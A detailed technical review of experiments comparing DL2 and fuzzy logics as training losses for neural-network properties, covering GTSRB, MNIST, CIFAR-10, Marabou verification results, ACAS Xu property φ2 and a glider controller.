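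The GTSRB rule required the probabilities of the signs in each group of related signs, such as speed limits or warnings, to add up to almost 0 or almost 1. A network can satisfy the rule while splitting its probability evenly between a 50 and a 60 km/h limit, but not between a speed limit and a warning. The rule joins the groups with "and", and each group's two options with "or". To isolate the effect of "and", Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan gave all the fuzzy logics the "or" of product logic, so the row for Łukasiewicz logic, for example, combines the Łukasiewicz "and" with the product "or".

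| "And" taken from | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.93% | 49.97% | 44.9% |
| DL2 | 88.16% | 77.25% | 68.1% |
| Gödel | 88.38% | 74.20% | 65.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 85.26% | 78.43% | 66.9% |
| Product | 86.52% | 77.56% | 67.1% |
| Yager | 87.47% | 76.47% | 66.9% |

Networks trained with each of the five logics satisfied the rule far more often than the baseline did, and their rates were within 4.2 points of each other. Łukasiewicz logic ranks first on rule satisfaction but has the lowest prediction accuracy. DL2 ranks third on rule satisfaction but first when that figure is multiplied by prediction accuracy, which is presumably why Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan describe it as slightly better than the fuzzy logics. They used the same product to choose which of the last ten epochs to report. The table doesn't show how much the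 results vary over repeated runs, so gaps of about a point are too small to rank the logics. The best evidence here that shadow-lifting helps is that Gödel logic, which ignores all but the worst group, comes last. But Łukasiewicz logic also lacks shadow-lifting, and networks trained with it satisfied the rule more often than those trained with DL2 or product logic.

The rules for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 tested implication ("if"). One rule requires the network to give "truck" at least as high a probability as "dog" whenever it gives "car" a probability of at least 0.1, because a car is more similar to a truck than to a dog. This time all the fuzzy logics used product logic's "and", so the rows of the next table differ only in their implication. The last Reichenbach variant squares both truth values, applies the implication and takes the square root of the result.

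| Implication | Fashion-MNIST, prediction | Fashion-MNIST, constraint | CIFAR-10, prediction | CIFAR-10, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.55% | 84.31% | 79.06% | 48.65% |
| DL2 | 77.88% | 89.15% | 78.55% | 52.21% |
| Gödel | 63.46% | 91.30% | 77.65% | 81.56% |
| Kleene–Dienes | 75.39% | 80.59% | 78.82% | 72.94% |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.64% | 97.28% | 76.06% | 87.75% |
| Goguen | 67.25% | 95.54% | 74.83% | 88.67% |
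| Reichenbach | 76.79% | 92.56% | 79.14% | 80.51% |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 77.06% | 93.63% | 78.30% | 80.87% |
| Reichenbach, squared | 76.88% | 95.94% | 78.31% | 90.74% |
| Yager | 74.14% | 80.15% | 77.81% | 73.19% |

In the table, the Reichenbach family did best overall, with large gains in constraint accuracy and almost no loss of prediction accuracy on either dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the Kleene–Dienes and Yager implications left constraint accuracy about 4 points below the baseline, and the Gödel implication reduced prediction accuracy by 14 points. The table therefore only partly supports the preview summary's claim that every logic significantly improved constraint accuracy and slightly reduced prediction accuracy.

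DL2 hardly improved on the baseline for CIFAR-10, while even the weakest fuzzy implication gained 24 points. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan thought the most likely reason was a poor choice of the weight on the logic loss, which they picked separately for each logic from a list of values. The formulas support this explanation. Suppose the network gives 0.50 to "car", 0.06 to "dog" and 0.02 to "truck". DL2 multiplies the excess of "car" over the threshold by the excess of "dog" over "truck", which gives 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.016. The fuzzy comparison in the preview divides the excess of "dog" over "truck" by the sum of their probabilities plus 0.05, which gives a loss of 0.04/0.13, or 0.31. The slope of the fuzzy loss with respect to the probability of "truck" is about 10, against 0.4 for DL2. DL2 therefore needed a much larger weight to have the same influence on training, yet its weight in the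 CIFAR-10 runs was the smallest.

In the same example, "car" is above the threshold, so the premise has a truth value of exactly 1, and every fuzzy implication in the table except the sigmoidal one returns the truth value of the conclusion. These implications differ from one another only when the network gives "car" less than 0.1, where in ordinary logic the rule is satisfied automatically. The spread from 73% to 91% on CIFAR-10 must therefore come mostly from how the implications treat those cases, and from the different weights.

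### Adding a search for violations

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan then rebuilt the experiment for a journal version, which they revised in March 2025. They had concluded that the training images contained too few violations to learn from, so they searched for violations with AutoPGD. They also replaced the hand-picked loss weights with GradNorm, which adjusts the two weights during training so that neither loss produces much larger gradients than the other.

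The networks were small and convolutional, and those for GTSRB had an extra component that can straighten a tilted sign. Each trained for 50 epochs, and all the training runs took about two and a half days in total on one graphics card. Apart from a separate verifier experiment with DL2 and a single fuzzy loss, the paper ranks the logics by attack score. For each logic, the tables show results from the point in the last tenth of training when prediction accuracy times attack score was highest. Since both were measured on the test images, this choice slightly inflates every logic's results.

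The simplest property, standard robustness, required that no class probability change by more than 0.1 anywhere in the cube. The cube's radius was 0.4 on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Because the property contains a single comparison, all four fuzzy logics have the same loss and share one row.

| Training | MNIST, prediction | MNIST, attack score | Fashion-MNIST, prediction | Fashion-MNIST, attack score |
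|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.17% | 0.02% | 89.79% | 0.02% |
| DL2 | 92.97% | 80.82% | 79.22% | 58.14% |
| Fuzzy | 91.02% | 93.47% | 75.23% | 86.89% |

The fuzzy comparison won by 13 points on MNIST and 29 on Fashion-MNIST, at a cost of 2 and 4 points of prediction accuracy. A likely reason is where each loss pushes hardest. If the largest change in probability is $d$, DL2's loss is $d-0.1$ for any violation, with a slope of 1 throughout. The fuzzy loss is

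$$\frac{d-0.1}{d+0.1}, \qquad \text{with slope} \qquad \frac{0.2}{(d+0.1)^2}$$

Its slope is 5 for a violation just over the limit and 0.17 when $d$ is 1. An attack score counts an image only if the attack ends within the limit, so a loss that is steepest for small violations should do well. GradNorm can rescale either loss as a whole, but it cannot change how the slope varies with $d$.

The trade-off with accuracy comes partly from the standard robustness property, which a useless network could satisfy perfectly by returning the same probabilities for every image. None of these networks is close to that, but the attack score alone cannot show how far a network has moved in that direction.

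### Traffic signs again, now under attack

For GTSRB, the journal version kept the rule about groups of signs, now with six groups, and required it to hold throughout the cube of radius 16/255 (about 0.06). Each group's total probability had to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Every fuzzy logic now used its own "or" as well as its own "and".

| Logic | Prediction accuracy | Random points | Attack score |
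|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.66% | 96.64% | 63.61% |
| DL2 | 98.27% | 98.77% | 88.61% |
| Gödel | 98.32% | 98.85% | 93.58% |
| Łukasiewicz | 98.05% | 98.95% | 94.21% |
| Product | 98.27% | 98.87% | 92.77% |
| Yager | 98.23% | 99.15% | 93.08% |

This is the clearest gain in the paper, since every logic raised the attack score by at least 25 points and lost less than one point of accuracy. The order is nearly the reverse of what shadow-lifting predicts. DL2 and product logic, the two that have the property, take the last two places. Gödel logic, which fails it everywhere and came last in the preview, is second here. It came first in another GTSRB run, reported in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan.

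The four fuzzy logics differ by only 1.4 points, which is too little to rank them, particularly because Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan attacked each network with the loss of its own logic. Łukasiewicz logic can give a false "or" zero loss, and this rule is an example. If an altered image lowers the total for the speed-limit group to 0.90, it violates the rule, which requires a total of at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. "At most 0.02" then has a truth value of 0.043 and "at least 0.98" has one of 0.957. These add up to just over 1, so the loss is zero.

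The same happens for every total between about 0.90 and 0.98. Within that range, the attack on the Łukasiewicz network has no slope to follow and cannot distinguish a violation from a harmless image. DL2's loss starts to rise once the total drops below 0.98. Some of Łukasiewicz logic's lead may therefore reflect violations that its own attack missed, though nobody has measured how many.

### Satisfying a rule by making its premise false

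A network can satisfy an "if" rule by making its premise false, which other researchers had called shortcut satisfaction or implication bias. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan counted how often the premise was false in an experiment on MNIST with a radius of 0.4.

The property combined two rules about even and odd digits. Under the even rule, if the even digits have a combined probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the true one must have a combined probability at least three times that of the odd digits. The odd rule swaps even and odd. For an image of a 4, the network should therefore assign most of the remaining probability to other even digits. About half the test images show an even digit, so each premise should be false about half the time.

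| Logic and implication | Prediction accuracy | Attack score | Even rule: premise false | Odd rule: premise false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.43% | 25.18% | 62.75% | 55.54% |
| DL2 | 91.50% | 72.39% | 16.97% | 90.52% |
| Gödel, Gödel | 91.66% | 89.47% | 94.45% | 94.96% |
| Gödel, Kleene–Dienes | 90.41% | 77.59% | 52.34% | 55.10% |
| Łukasiewicz | 90.83% | 99.93% | 0% | 100% |
| Product, Goguen | 91.00% | 48.27% | 70.45% | 59.58% |
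| Product, Reichenbach | 91.10% | 99.94% | 0% | 100% |
| Product, sigmoidal Reichenbach | 90.97% | 99.72% | 0% | 100% |
| Yager | 90.70% | 99.57% | 0% | 100% |

Four logics had almost perfect attack scores. The last two columns show that in their networks, the premise of the even rule was always true and that of the odd rule always false, whatever digit the image showed. The paper says the total probability of the even digits never exceeded the threshold, but the percentages imply that it was always at least 0.6, even for an image of a 7.

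Such a network can still read the 7 correctly. For example, it might give 0.20 to 7 and 0.16 to each of the five even digits, so 7 still has the highest score. The even digits total 0.80, which is more than three times 0.20, so the even rule holds. The odd digits total only 0.20, so the premise of the odd rule is false and that rule holds too. The network technically satisfied the property by becoming less confident about odd digits, which explains how prediction accuracy stayed around 91% for every logic.

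The network trained with the Gödel implication avoided the rules in a different way. Most of the time, it kept the total even and odd probabilities both between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither rule applied. Because these totals add up to 1, the two premises can never both be true, and the share of cases in which both are false is the sum of the percentages of cases in which each is false, minus 100. This share is 89% for the Gödel network and 18% for the baseline.

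Only the Kleene–Dienes implication kept the premises near the expected half. Its attack score of 77.59% is lower than those of the four leaders, but it is probably a better indication of whether the network learned the intended relation. DL2 scored 72.39%, with a strong bias towards even digits. Ranking these logics by attack score alone would favour those whose networks satisfied the constraint without learning the intended relation.

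#### Cats, dogs and frogs

On CIFAR-10, making the premises false ruined the networks' predictions. The property had one rule for each of the ten classes. The cat rule required "dog" to be at least as probable as "frog" whenever "cat" had a probability of at least 0.1. Each premise now concerned a single class instead of a sum of five, so a network that made the premise false for a picture of a cat could hardly answer "cat". The radius was 24/255, about 0.09. As in the even/odd experiment, the networks first trained for 10 epochs without the logic loss to give them sensible starting predictions.

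| Logic and implication | Prediction accuracy | Random points | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.83% | 64.96% | 36.96% |
| DL2 | 65.54% | 78.23% | 61.69% |
| Gödel, Gödel | 58.94% | 65.08% | 86.08% |
| Gödel, Kleene–Dienes | 13.93% | 99.38% | 21.79% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.66% | 99.97% | 97.07% |
| Product, Goguen | 52.50% | 97.65% | 79.65% |
| Product, Reichenbach | 13.06% | 99.93% | 13.25% |
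| Product, sigmoidal Reichenbach | 16.05% | 99.21% | 9.54% |
| Yager | 16.59% | 99.47% | 24.60% |

Łukasiewicz logic has the highest attack score, 97.07%, but its network labels only 18.66% of the images correctly, and guessing would get 10%. A network can easily get a high attack score without learning anything about the images. Suppose it gives every image 0.5 for "airplane" and 0.5 for "ship". The airplane rule requires "ship" to have at least as much as "dog", and the ship rule requires "airplane" to have at least as much as "deer". Both rules hold, and the other eight hold because their premises are false, so no attack could find a violation.

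Four other networks, trained with the Kleene–Dienes, Yager and two Reichenbach implications, lost most of their accuracy. They satisfied the property at over 99% of random points, but their scores under attack were below the baseline's 36.96%. One possible reason is that a fuzzy loss can be very small even when the property fails. If "cat" has probability 0.100, "dog" 0.099 and "frog" 0.101, the cat rule is violated, but the relative difference is only 0.01. A network that gave all classes nearly equal probabilities would have a low loss, and an attack could easily make it violate the property.

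The result for Gödel logic cannot be a valid measure of robustness. Its network satisfied the property at 65.08% of random points but in 86.08% of attacks. A working attack would find violations at least as often as random sampling does, so this attack was failing badly. The property can hold throughout the cube for at most about 65% of the images, which is no better than the baseline's rate at random points. Gödel logic's apparent gain of 49 points over the baseline may be largely an artefact of a weak attack.

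The table marks the Goguen implication as the best result, but Gödel logic has the highest product of prediction accuracy and attack score, which is the paper's criterion for choosing what to report. Gödel scores 50.7%, Goguen 41.8% and DL2 40.4%. If the Gödel figure is unreliable, Goguen and DL2 lead with nearly equal scores, and DL2's network is 13 percentage points more accurate.

DL2 was the only logic that improved prediction accuracy, and its formula may explain why. Suppose a search has altered a picture of a cat until the network gives 0.05 to "cat", 0.01 to "dog" and 0.03 to "frog". The premise is false because "cat" is below 0.1, so the rule holds and DL2's penalty is zero. The fuzzy logics treat the premise as partly true, with a value of 0.67, and give the conclusion a value of 0.5. Their losses for this rule alone are as follows.

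| Implication | Loss | Does the loss fall if "cat" falls further? |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 | no |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.17 | yes |
| Goguen | 0.25 | yes |
| Reichenbach | 0.33 | yes |
| Yager | 0.37 | yes |
| Gödel | 0.50 | no |
| Kleene–Dienes | 0.50 | no |

Four of the fuzzy implications thus further lower the probability of "cat" on a picture of a cat. The Kleene–Dienes implication does the same when its conclusion is less true than in this example. Only the Gödel implication never does, and its network kept nearly all its accuracy. But this does not fully explain the differences in accuracy, because the Goguen implication also lowers the probability of the correct class, and its network kept 52.50%.

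The search for violations probably lowered prediction accuracy further. In the preview, which used a similar rule with the same threshold but no search, no logic's prediction accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 74%. A search that maximises the logic loss can produce altered pictures in which the true class has already lost most of its probability. GradNorm may also have contributed, because it keeps the logic loss influential throughout training. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

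### Gradients, shadow-lifting and a best logic

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan drew three main conclusions from the training experiments in the journal version. One is that training with any logic generally improves the attack score and slightly lowers accuracy. This holds for traffic signs, and for standard robustness if a loss of 6 to 15 points counts as slight. It holds for the even/odd property only if escapes count as success. On CIFAR-10, four of the eight logics scored below the baseline and five lost more than 40 points of accuracy.

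They also concluded that strong gradients matter more than theoretical properties such as shadow-lifting. The claim that theoretical properties matter less is well supported, since the traffic-sign results went against shadow-lifting and matched the other theoretical criteria no better. Łukasiewicz logic has the highest consistency score and came first on traffic signs, but Gödel logic came second even though its implication has the lowest score.

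The theory also favoured implications that follow both modus ponens, making the conclusion truer when the premise is true, and modus tollens, making the premise less true when the conclusion is false. Only the Reichenbach implication closely follows both. It had the highest score on even and odd digits and one of the lowest on CIFAR-10. Making the premise less true is also how a network satisfies a rule without making its conclusion truer, so modus tollens can cause the trouble in training even though it looks like sound reasoning.

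The evidence that strong gradients help is weaker. Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic, whose "and" passes on a full gradient wherever the gradient is not zero, came ahead of product logic on traffic signs. But DL2's "and" passes on the full gradient everywhere, and DL2 came last. DL2's comparison and "or" also differ from those of the fuzzy logics, so the experiment cannot show which part held it back. No experiment in the paper varied only the strength of the gradients.

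They declined to name a best logic because the result depends on the network, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, number of steps and restarts in the attack, and a setting in GradNorm. They considered it difficult, if not impossible, to give a general answer across all of these, and recommended studying which kinds of property need which kinds of formula. In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues still called it unclear which logic suits this kind of training better. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues reported the first verifier results covering all five logics in May of that year.

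## 2025: the first verifier run, DL2 against a single fuzzy loss

The journal version also contains one small experiment that produced proofs. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained three networks with the same tiny convolutional design on MNIST: one on the data alone, one with DL2 and one with a fuzzy loss. They then ran the Marabou verifier on each.

The property was strong classification robustness with a threshold δ of 3 on the raw scores. The training radius was 0.4, which is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. For verification, they picked 500 of the 10,000 test images at random and ran Marabou through Vehicle, with a limit of 30 seconds per image at each of five radii from 0.1 to 0.4.

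### A property that Marabou could check

Their other robustness experiments used standard robustness, which their tools could not verify because it compares two runs of the network.

This was probably a limit of the tools at the time, not of the property. Once the original image is fixed, the network's ten outputs for it are known, and only its outputs for the altered image are left to analyse. Casadio and colleagues had already verified standard robustness for at least 97% of images in networks trained for a stricter property, Lipschitz robustness, which limits the change in the outputs in proportion to the change in the input. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes using Vehicle to check a property "effectively equivalent to standard robustness", one training point at a time.

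The other obstacle was that Marabou could not handle softmax, so Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan applied the threshold to raw scores instead of probabilities. They admit that raw scores are harder to interpret because they have no upper or lower limit.

The resulting property is a single comparison, "3 is at most the true digit's score". If $s$ is that score on the worst image the search finds, the two losses are

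$$\text{DL2: } \max(3-s,\,0) \qquad\qquad \text{fuzzy: } \frac{\max(3-s,\,0)}{3+|s|}$$

The second formula is the loss under Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logic, so the results have one fuzzy row instead of four. The experiment tests only two ways of scoring a comparison, so it cannot rank the fuzzy logics or evaluate DL2's "and".

The DL2 loss has a slope of 1 wherever the score is below 3. The fuzzy loss has a slope of $6/(3+s)^2$ for scores between 0 and 3, which is 0.24 at a score of 2 and rises towards 0.67 as the score approaches 0. Below 0, the fuzzy loss stays at 1, so its slope is zero. If the search finds an image on which the true digit scores −2, only DL2 corrects the network. On standard robustness, the fuzzy loss was steepest for violations just over the limit, and it beat DL2 on attack score. Here its slope shrinks as the score rises from 0 towards the threshold, so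 there was no particular reason to expect it to beat DL2 again.

### The published rates

| Radius | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.87% | 99.80% | 99.80% |
| 0.2 | 0.68% | 92.98% | 92.70% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 55.29% | 52.16% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 33.91% | 27.18% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20.51% | 9.22% |

The DL2 and fuzzy networks are level at the two smallest radii. DL2 does better at larger radii, and at the training radius its rate is more than twice that of the fuzzy network. On unaltered images, DL2's prediction accuracy was slightly lower than the fuzzy network's (93.07% against 94.87%), and the baseline's was 96.50%.

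Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan do not say which loss is better. They emphasize that both improved on the baseline, and that the verified rates at 0.4 were below the attack scores, which were 100% for both trained networks. On a 2025 poster, they concluded that such training "yields some formal guarantees but fails to establish strong ones".

### Putting the timeouts back

These rates leave out timeouts, so the percentages for the two networks have different denominators. At radius 0.4, Marabou settled 356 images for the DL2 network and 293 for the fuzzy one. Vehicle's tutorial chapter *Property-Driven Training* instead counts successes out of all 500 images, so a Fashion-MNIST network with 149 successes scores 29.8%.

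The missing counts follow from the published fractions. For DL2 at 0.4, the fraction is 73/356, so Marabou proved the property for 73 of the 500 images, found counterexamples for 283 and timed out on the other 144. The last column of the next table gives the range in which the true share of images satisfying the property must lie. The lower end assumes that every image that timed out violates the property, and the upper end assumes that none does.

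| Radius | Loss | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts | True share satisfying the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | DL2 | 495 | 1 | 4 | 99.0–99.8% |
| 0.1 | Fuzzy | 498 | 1 | 1 | 99.6–99.8% |
| 0.2 | DL2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 76.8–94.2% |
| 0.2 | Fuzzy | 368 | 29 | 103 | 73.6–94.2% |
| 0.3 | DL2 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 36.6–70.4% |
| 0.3 | Fuzzy | 157 | 144 | 199 | 31.4–71.2% |
| 0.35 | DL2 | 117 | 228 | 155 | 23.4–54.4% |
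| 0.35 | Fuzzy | 84 | 225 | 191 | 16.8–55.0% |
| 0.4 | DL2 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 14.6–43.4% |
| 0.4 | Fuzzy | 27 | 266 | 207 | 5.4–46.8% |

DL2 still leads in proofs. At radius 0.4, its relative lead grows from 2.2 to 2.7 times the fuzzy rate. The DL2 network is the better choice for getting as many proofs as possible within 30 seconds per image at every radius except 0.1.

The results don't show whether the DL2 network violates the property less often, because the two networks' ranges overlap at every radius, and from 0.3 upwards DL2's range lies entirely inside the fuzzy one. At 0.4, Marabou found slightly more counterexamples for DL2 (283, against 266 for the fuzzy loss), but a gap of 17 images could easily be chance. At 0.2, it found 29 for each network, so DL2's 16 extra proofs are matched by 16 fewer timeouts. This is what one would expect if the two networks were equally robust and DL2's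 was easier to analyse. Since both have the same architecture, the difference would have to come from the weights, for instance from how many ReLU units can change state inside the cube.

Although the ranges overlap, some outcomes are more likely than others. Suppose the property holds for the same fraction of timeouts in both networks. At 0.4, DL2 would then keep its lead unless that fraction exceeded 73%. At 0.3 the threshold is 87%, and at 0.2 the fuzzy network could at best tie. Fractions that high are possible because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample but must cover every case to prove a property. The property therefore probably holds more often among the timeouts than among the settled queries. The fraction could also differ between the networks. A longer time limit or a second verifier would narrow the ranges, but the published results cover only one time limit and one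 verifier.

Across the three networks, 1,425 of the 7,500 queries timed out. At 30 seconds each, the timeouts took up almost 12 of the experiment's roughly 19 hours, if the queries ran one after another.

The gain over the baseline holds however timeouts are counted. At 0.2, the baseline satisfied the property for at most 11.8% of the images, counting every timeout as a success, while the fuzzy network satisfied it for at least 73.6%. From 0.3 upwards, Marabou found a counterexample for every image with the baseline. However, the baseline trained only on unaltered images. The experiment didn't include a network trained on altered images with the ordinary prediction loss, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the logic and how much from the altered images.

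### Why the attacks found nothing

At radius 0.4, Marabou found violations for 283 of 500 images in the DL2 network and 266 in the fuzzy one. The attack scores of 100% were therefore too high by at least 56.6 and 53.2 percentage points on these 500 images.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan give two reasons. The attack's settings may have been poor, and even a perfect search during training would guarantee nothing about the finished network. (At one point they write that this kind of training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It is a lower bound, as they say later in the paper, because the search can only fall short of the true worst image.)

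A more specific reason is probably that both losses are flat wherever the property already holds. Both trained networks satisfied it at 100% of random points, so practically every random restart began with no slope to follow, and the attack did little more than test a few extra random points. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues later saw the same pattern at radius 0.1, where a DL2 network scored 100% when the attack used the network's own training loss but 62.7% when it used a loss that does not go flat.

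The same thing probably happened in training, so that the logic loss stopped changing the weights while violations remained elsewhere in the cube. The verified rate would then depend partly on how far each loss had pushed the scores past 3 before it stopped affecting the weights.

The baseline's attack score was also surprisingly high, at 79.68%. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan attribute this to the weakness of the property, which a network can satisfy by giving every digit a score above 3. That may be why 90.88% of random points passed, but it can't explain the attack score. Marabou showed that the property fails somewhere in the cube for all 500 images, so the attack must have missed most of the violations.

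### Raising every score at once

The weakness they describe is real, though, and it limits the value of the proofs. The prediction loss depends only on the differences between the ten scores, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. A fully connected layer normally adds a separate constant, called a bias, to each output score. Training can therefore reduce the logic loss by raising all ten biases by the same amount, without changing the prediction loss.

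Suppose the true digit is 7 and its score falls to −2 on the worst image in a cube. Adding 5 to every score raises it to 3, and the property then holds throughout the cube. But if 9 scored higher than 7 on that image, it still does, so the network still misclassifies the 7 as a 9. With a large enough constant added to its scores, even the baseline would satisfy the property for all 500 images without correcting any misclassifications.

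The published results don't include the rival digits' scores, so we can't tell how far training shifted all the scores together in either network. Prediction accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points, which shows that training also had other effects. But DL2's 73 proofs at radius 0.4 do not establish that 73 images keep their labels.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan suggest also requiring every other score to stay below the threshold, which would guarantee the label but raise the number of queries per image from 1 to 10. Classification robustness, which the 2026 comparison used, would also guarantee the label. Its nine comparisons need neither softmax nor probabilities, and they are joined by "and", so the four fuzzy logics could have produced different losses.

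### One network per loss

Each row of the published table describes a single trained network. The baseline's fractions at the larger radii have a denominator of 500, the number of images, and the paper reports no repeated runs or measure of spread.

The choice of images is a secondary concern. DL2's lead in proofs is 3.2 percentage points at 0.2, 5.2 at 0.3 and 9.2 at 0.4. If one treats the two sets of results as independent samples, picking a different 500 images would typically shift that lead by about 3 points at 0.2 and 0.3, and by about 2 points at 0.4. The choice of images could therefore explain the lead at 0.2 but not the one at 0.4.

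Retraining the networks could change much more. When Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues trained networks with DL2 on the same property using five random seeds, at radius 0.1 and with a different threshold, the verified rate had a standard deviation of 10.3 points. If the spread was similar in the 2025 experiment, another pair of training runs could have erased DL2's 9.2-point lead or doubled it.

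## 2025: controller properties of the ACAS Xu kind

The verified results so far concern small changes to an image. Engineers who verify controllers usually check a different kind of property. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (carry on), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

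Property φ2 applies when the intruder is distant and much slower, at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score, which would make it the worst option. This requirement is weak, since a network can satisfy it and still advise a strong right turn.

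The input region of φ2 is one fixed box of sensor readings, so the property holds or fails for a network as a whole. A logic's verified score would therefore be the number of networks, out of 45, that are proved to satisfy φ2. Verifiers can handle networks of this size. The 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

The condition on the outputs also has a different form. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues point out that a controller property typically forbids an unsafe action without choosing among the safe ones. For example, φ2 requires "clear of conflict" to score less than at least one of weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. This condition joins four comparisons with "or", and classification robustness doesn't test how a logic handles "or".

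### The missing training data

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues did not train on ACAS Xu because its training data is not public. Others have worked around this. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes substitute test sets of 5,000 random inputs per network, labelled with the original network's answers. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), Boetius, Leue and Sutter retrained the networks on random inputs with the original scores as targets. *Prophecy* (2025) reports 288,165 labelled training inputs and 96,056 test inputs for one network.

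Substitute labels from the original networks are sometimes wrong, because 34 of the 45 networks violate φ2. Where the original network violates it, the prediction loss pushes the new network towards the same mistake while the logic loss pushes it away. Boetius and colleagues excluded such inputs when measuring how much accuracy the retrained networks had kept. The missing data doesn't rule out a comparison of logics on ACAS Xu, but the comparison would need a similar precaution.

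### φ2 under the five logics

Suppose that, somewhere in the box, a network gives "clear of conflict" a score of 5.0, weak left 4.0, weak right 3.0, strong left 2.0 and strong right 1.0. All four alternatives in the "or" are then false. The next table gives each logic's loss for these scores, and its loss when the score for weak left is raised to 4.9, so that the first alternative nearly holds. The last four columns show how fast the loss falls as each score rises from its original value. The calculation uses "at most" instead of "less than", which matters only for exact ties.

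| Logic | Loss, weak left at 4.0 | Loss, weak left at 4.9 | Slope, weak left | Slope, weak right | Slope, strong left | Slope, strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 24 | 2.4 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Gödel | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.123 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.0079 | 0.0007 | 0.0088 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 |
| Yager (exponent 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

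DL2 multiplies the four gaps, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4, so its loss approaches zero when any one gap does. The slope for the nearest alternative does not shrink as its gap closes, because it depends only on the other three gaps. When weak left reaches 4.9, its slope is still 24, while the slopes for the others drop to a tenth of their earlier values. All the slopes shrink when several alternatives are close at once. With all four gaps at 0.1, each slope is only 0.001.

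A product of four gaps is also very sensitive to scale. Doubling every gap multiplies the loss by 16, so a few severe violations could dominate training, even with automatic balancing.

Product logic behaves much like DL2 because its loss for an "or" is the product of the four relative differences. These differences stay below 1 when all scores are positive, so the loss is small, but every alternative receives some gradient.

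Gödel logic passes gradient only to the nearest alternative. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that this makes results fragile, and the nearest alternative may indeed change from one training step to the next. But an "or" needs only one true part, so concentrating on the nearest is defensible. The Gödel loss also pushes down the score for "clear of conflict", which brings all four alternatives closer.

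A more serious problem with Łukasiewicz and Yager logic is that they can give zero loss to an "or" statement that is false, and with four alternatives they do so for almost any violation. If all the scores are positive, the Łukasiewicz loss is zero whenever each alternative scores at least a seventh as much as "clear of conflict". For Yager logic with exponent 2, the threshold is a third. Both logics would probably do badly on φ2 in this form, but nobody seems to have tried it.

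An engineer could avoid the problem by writing φ2 differently. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) expresses it as a single comparison, in which the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most the highest of the other scores. All four fuzzy logics then give a loss of 0.111, the same as Gödel's "or", and DL2 gives 1. A ranking of the logics on ACAS Xu could therefore depend on which of two equivalent formulas the researchers chose.

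(Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues also translate φ2, but two misprints get in the way. They list the intruder's 60 feet per second as a lower bound, which describes fast intruders, and their table of operators swaps DL2's "and" and "or". With the swapped formula, the loss would be zero only if all four alternatives held. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues have the two the right way round.)

### A glider in place of an aircraft

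In place of ACAS Xu, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues trained a controller for a small simulated glider modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. The glider should descend along the line y = −x. The network takes six inputs (two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the two position coordinates) and outputs one number between 0.181 and 0.193, which sets the glider's centre of mass. A higher value makes the glider pitch down. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

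They trained separate networks for four properties:

- Far above the line, the output is at least 0.187, so that the glider pitches down.
- Close to the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output stays between 0.184 and 0.19.
- Just above the line and diving fast, the output is at most 0.187, so that the glider pitches up.
- Close to the line, the output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input (smoothness).

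Each network trained for 100 epochs, with a search of 50 steps and 80 random restarts. The next table gives the attack scores and the root-mean-square prediction error. Every percentage matches a whole number of inputs out of 64, so the test set probably had 64 inputs, and the counts are inferred from that size. It would also fit the 216 records that the companion study, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, collected from nine simulated flights.

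| Property | Training | Attack score | Inferred count | Error, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line | Baseline | 34.38% | 22 | 0.36 |
| | DL2 | 98.44% | 63 | 0.66 |
| | Fuzzy | 98.44% | 63 | 0.69 |
| Close to the line | Baseline | 0% | 0 | 0.36 |
| | DL2 | 95.31% | 61 | 1.04 |
| | Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product (each) | 82.81% | 53 | 1.08 |
| | Yager | 85.94% | 55 | 1.12 |
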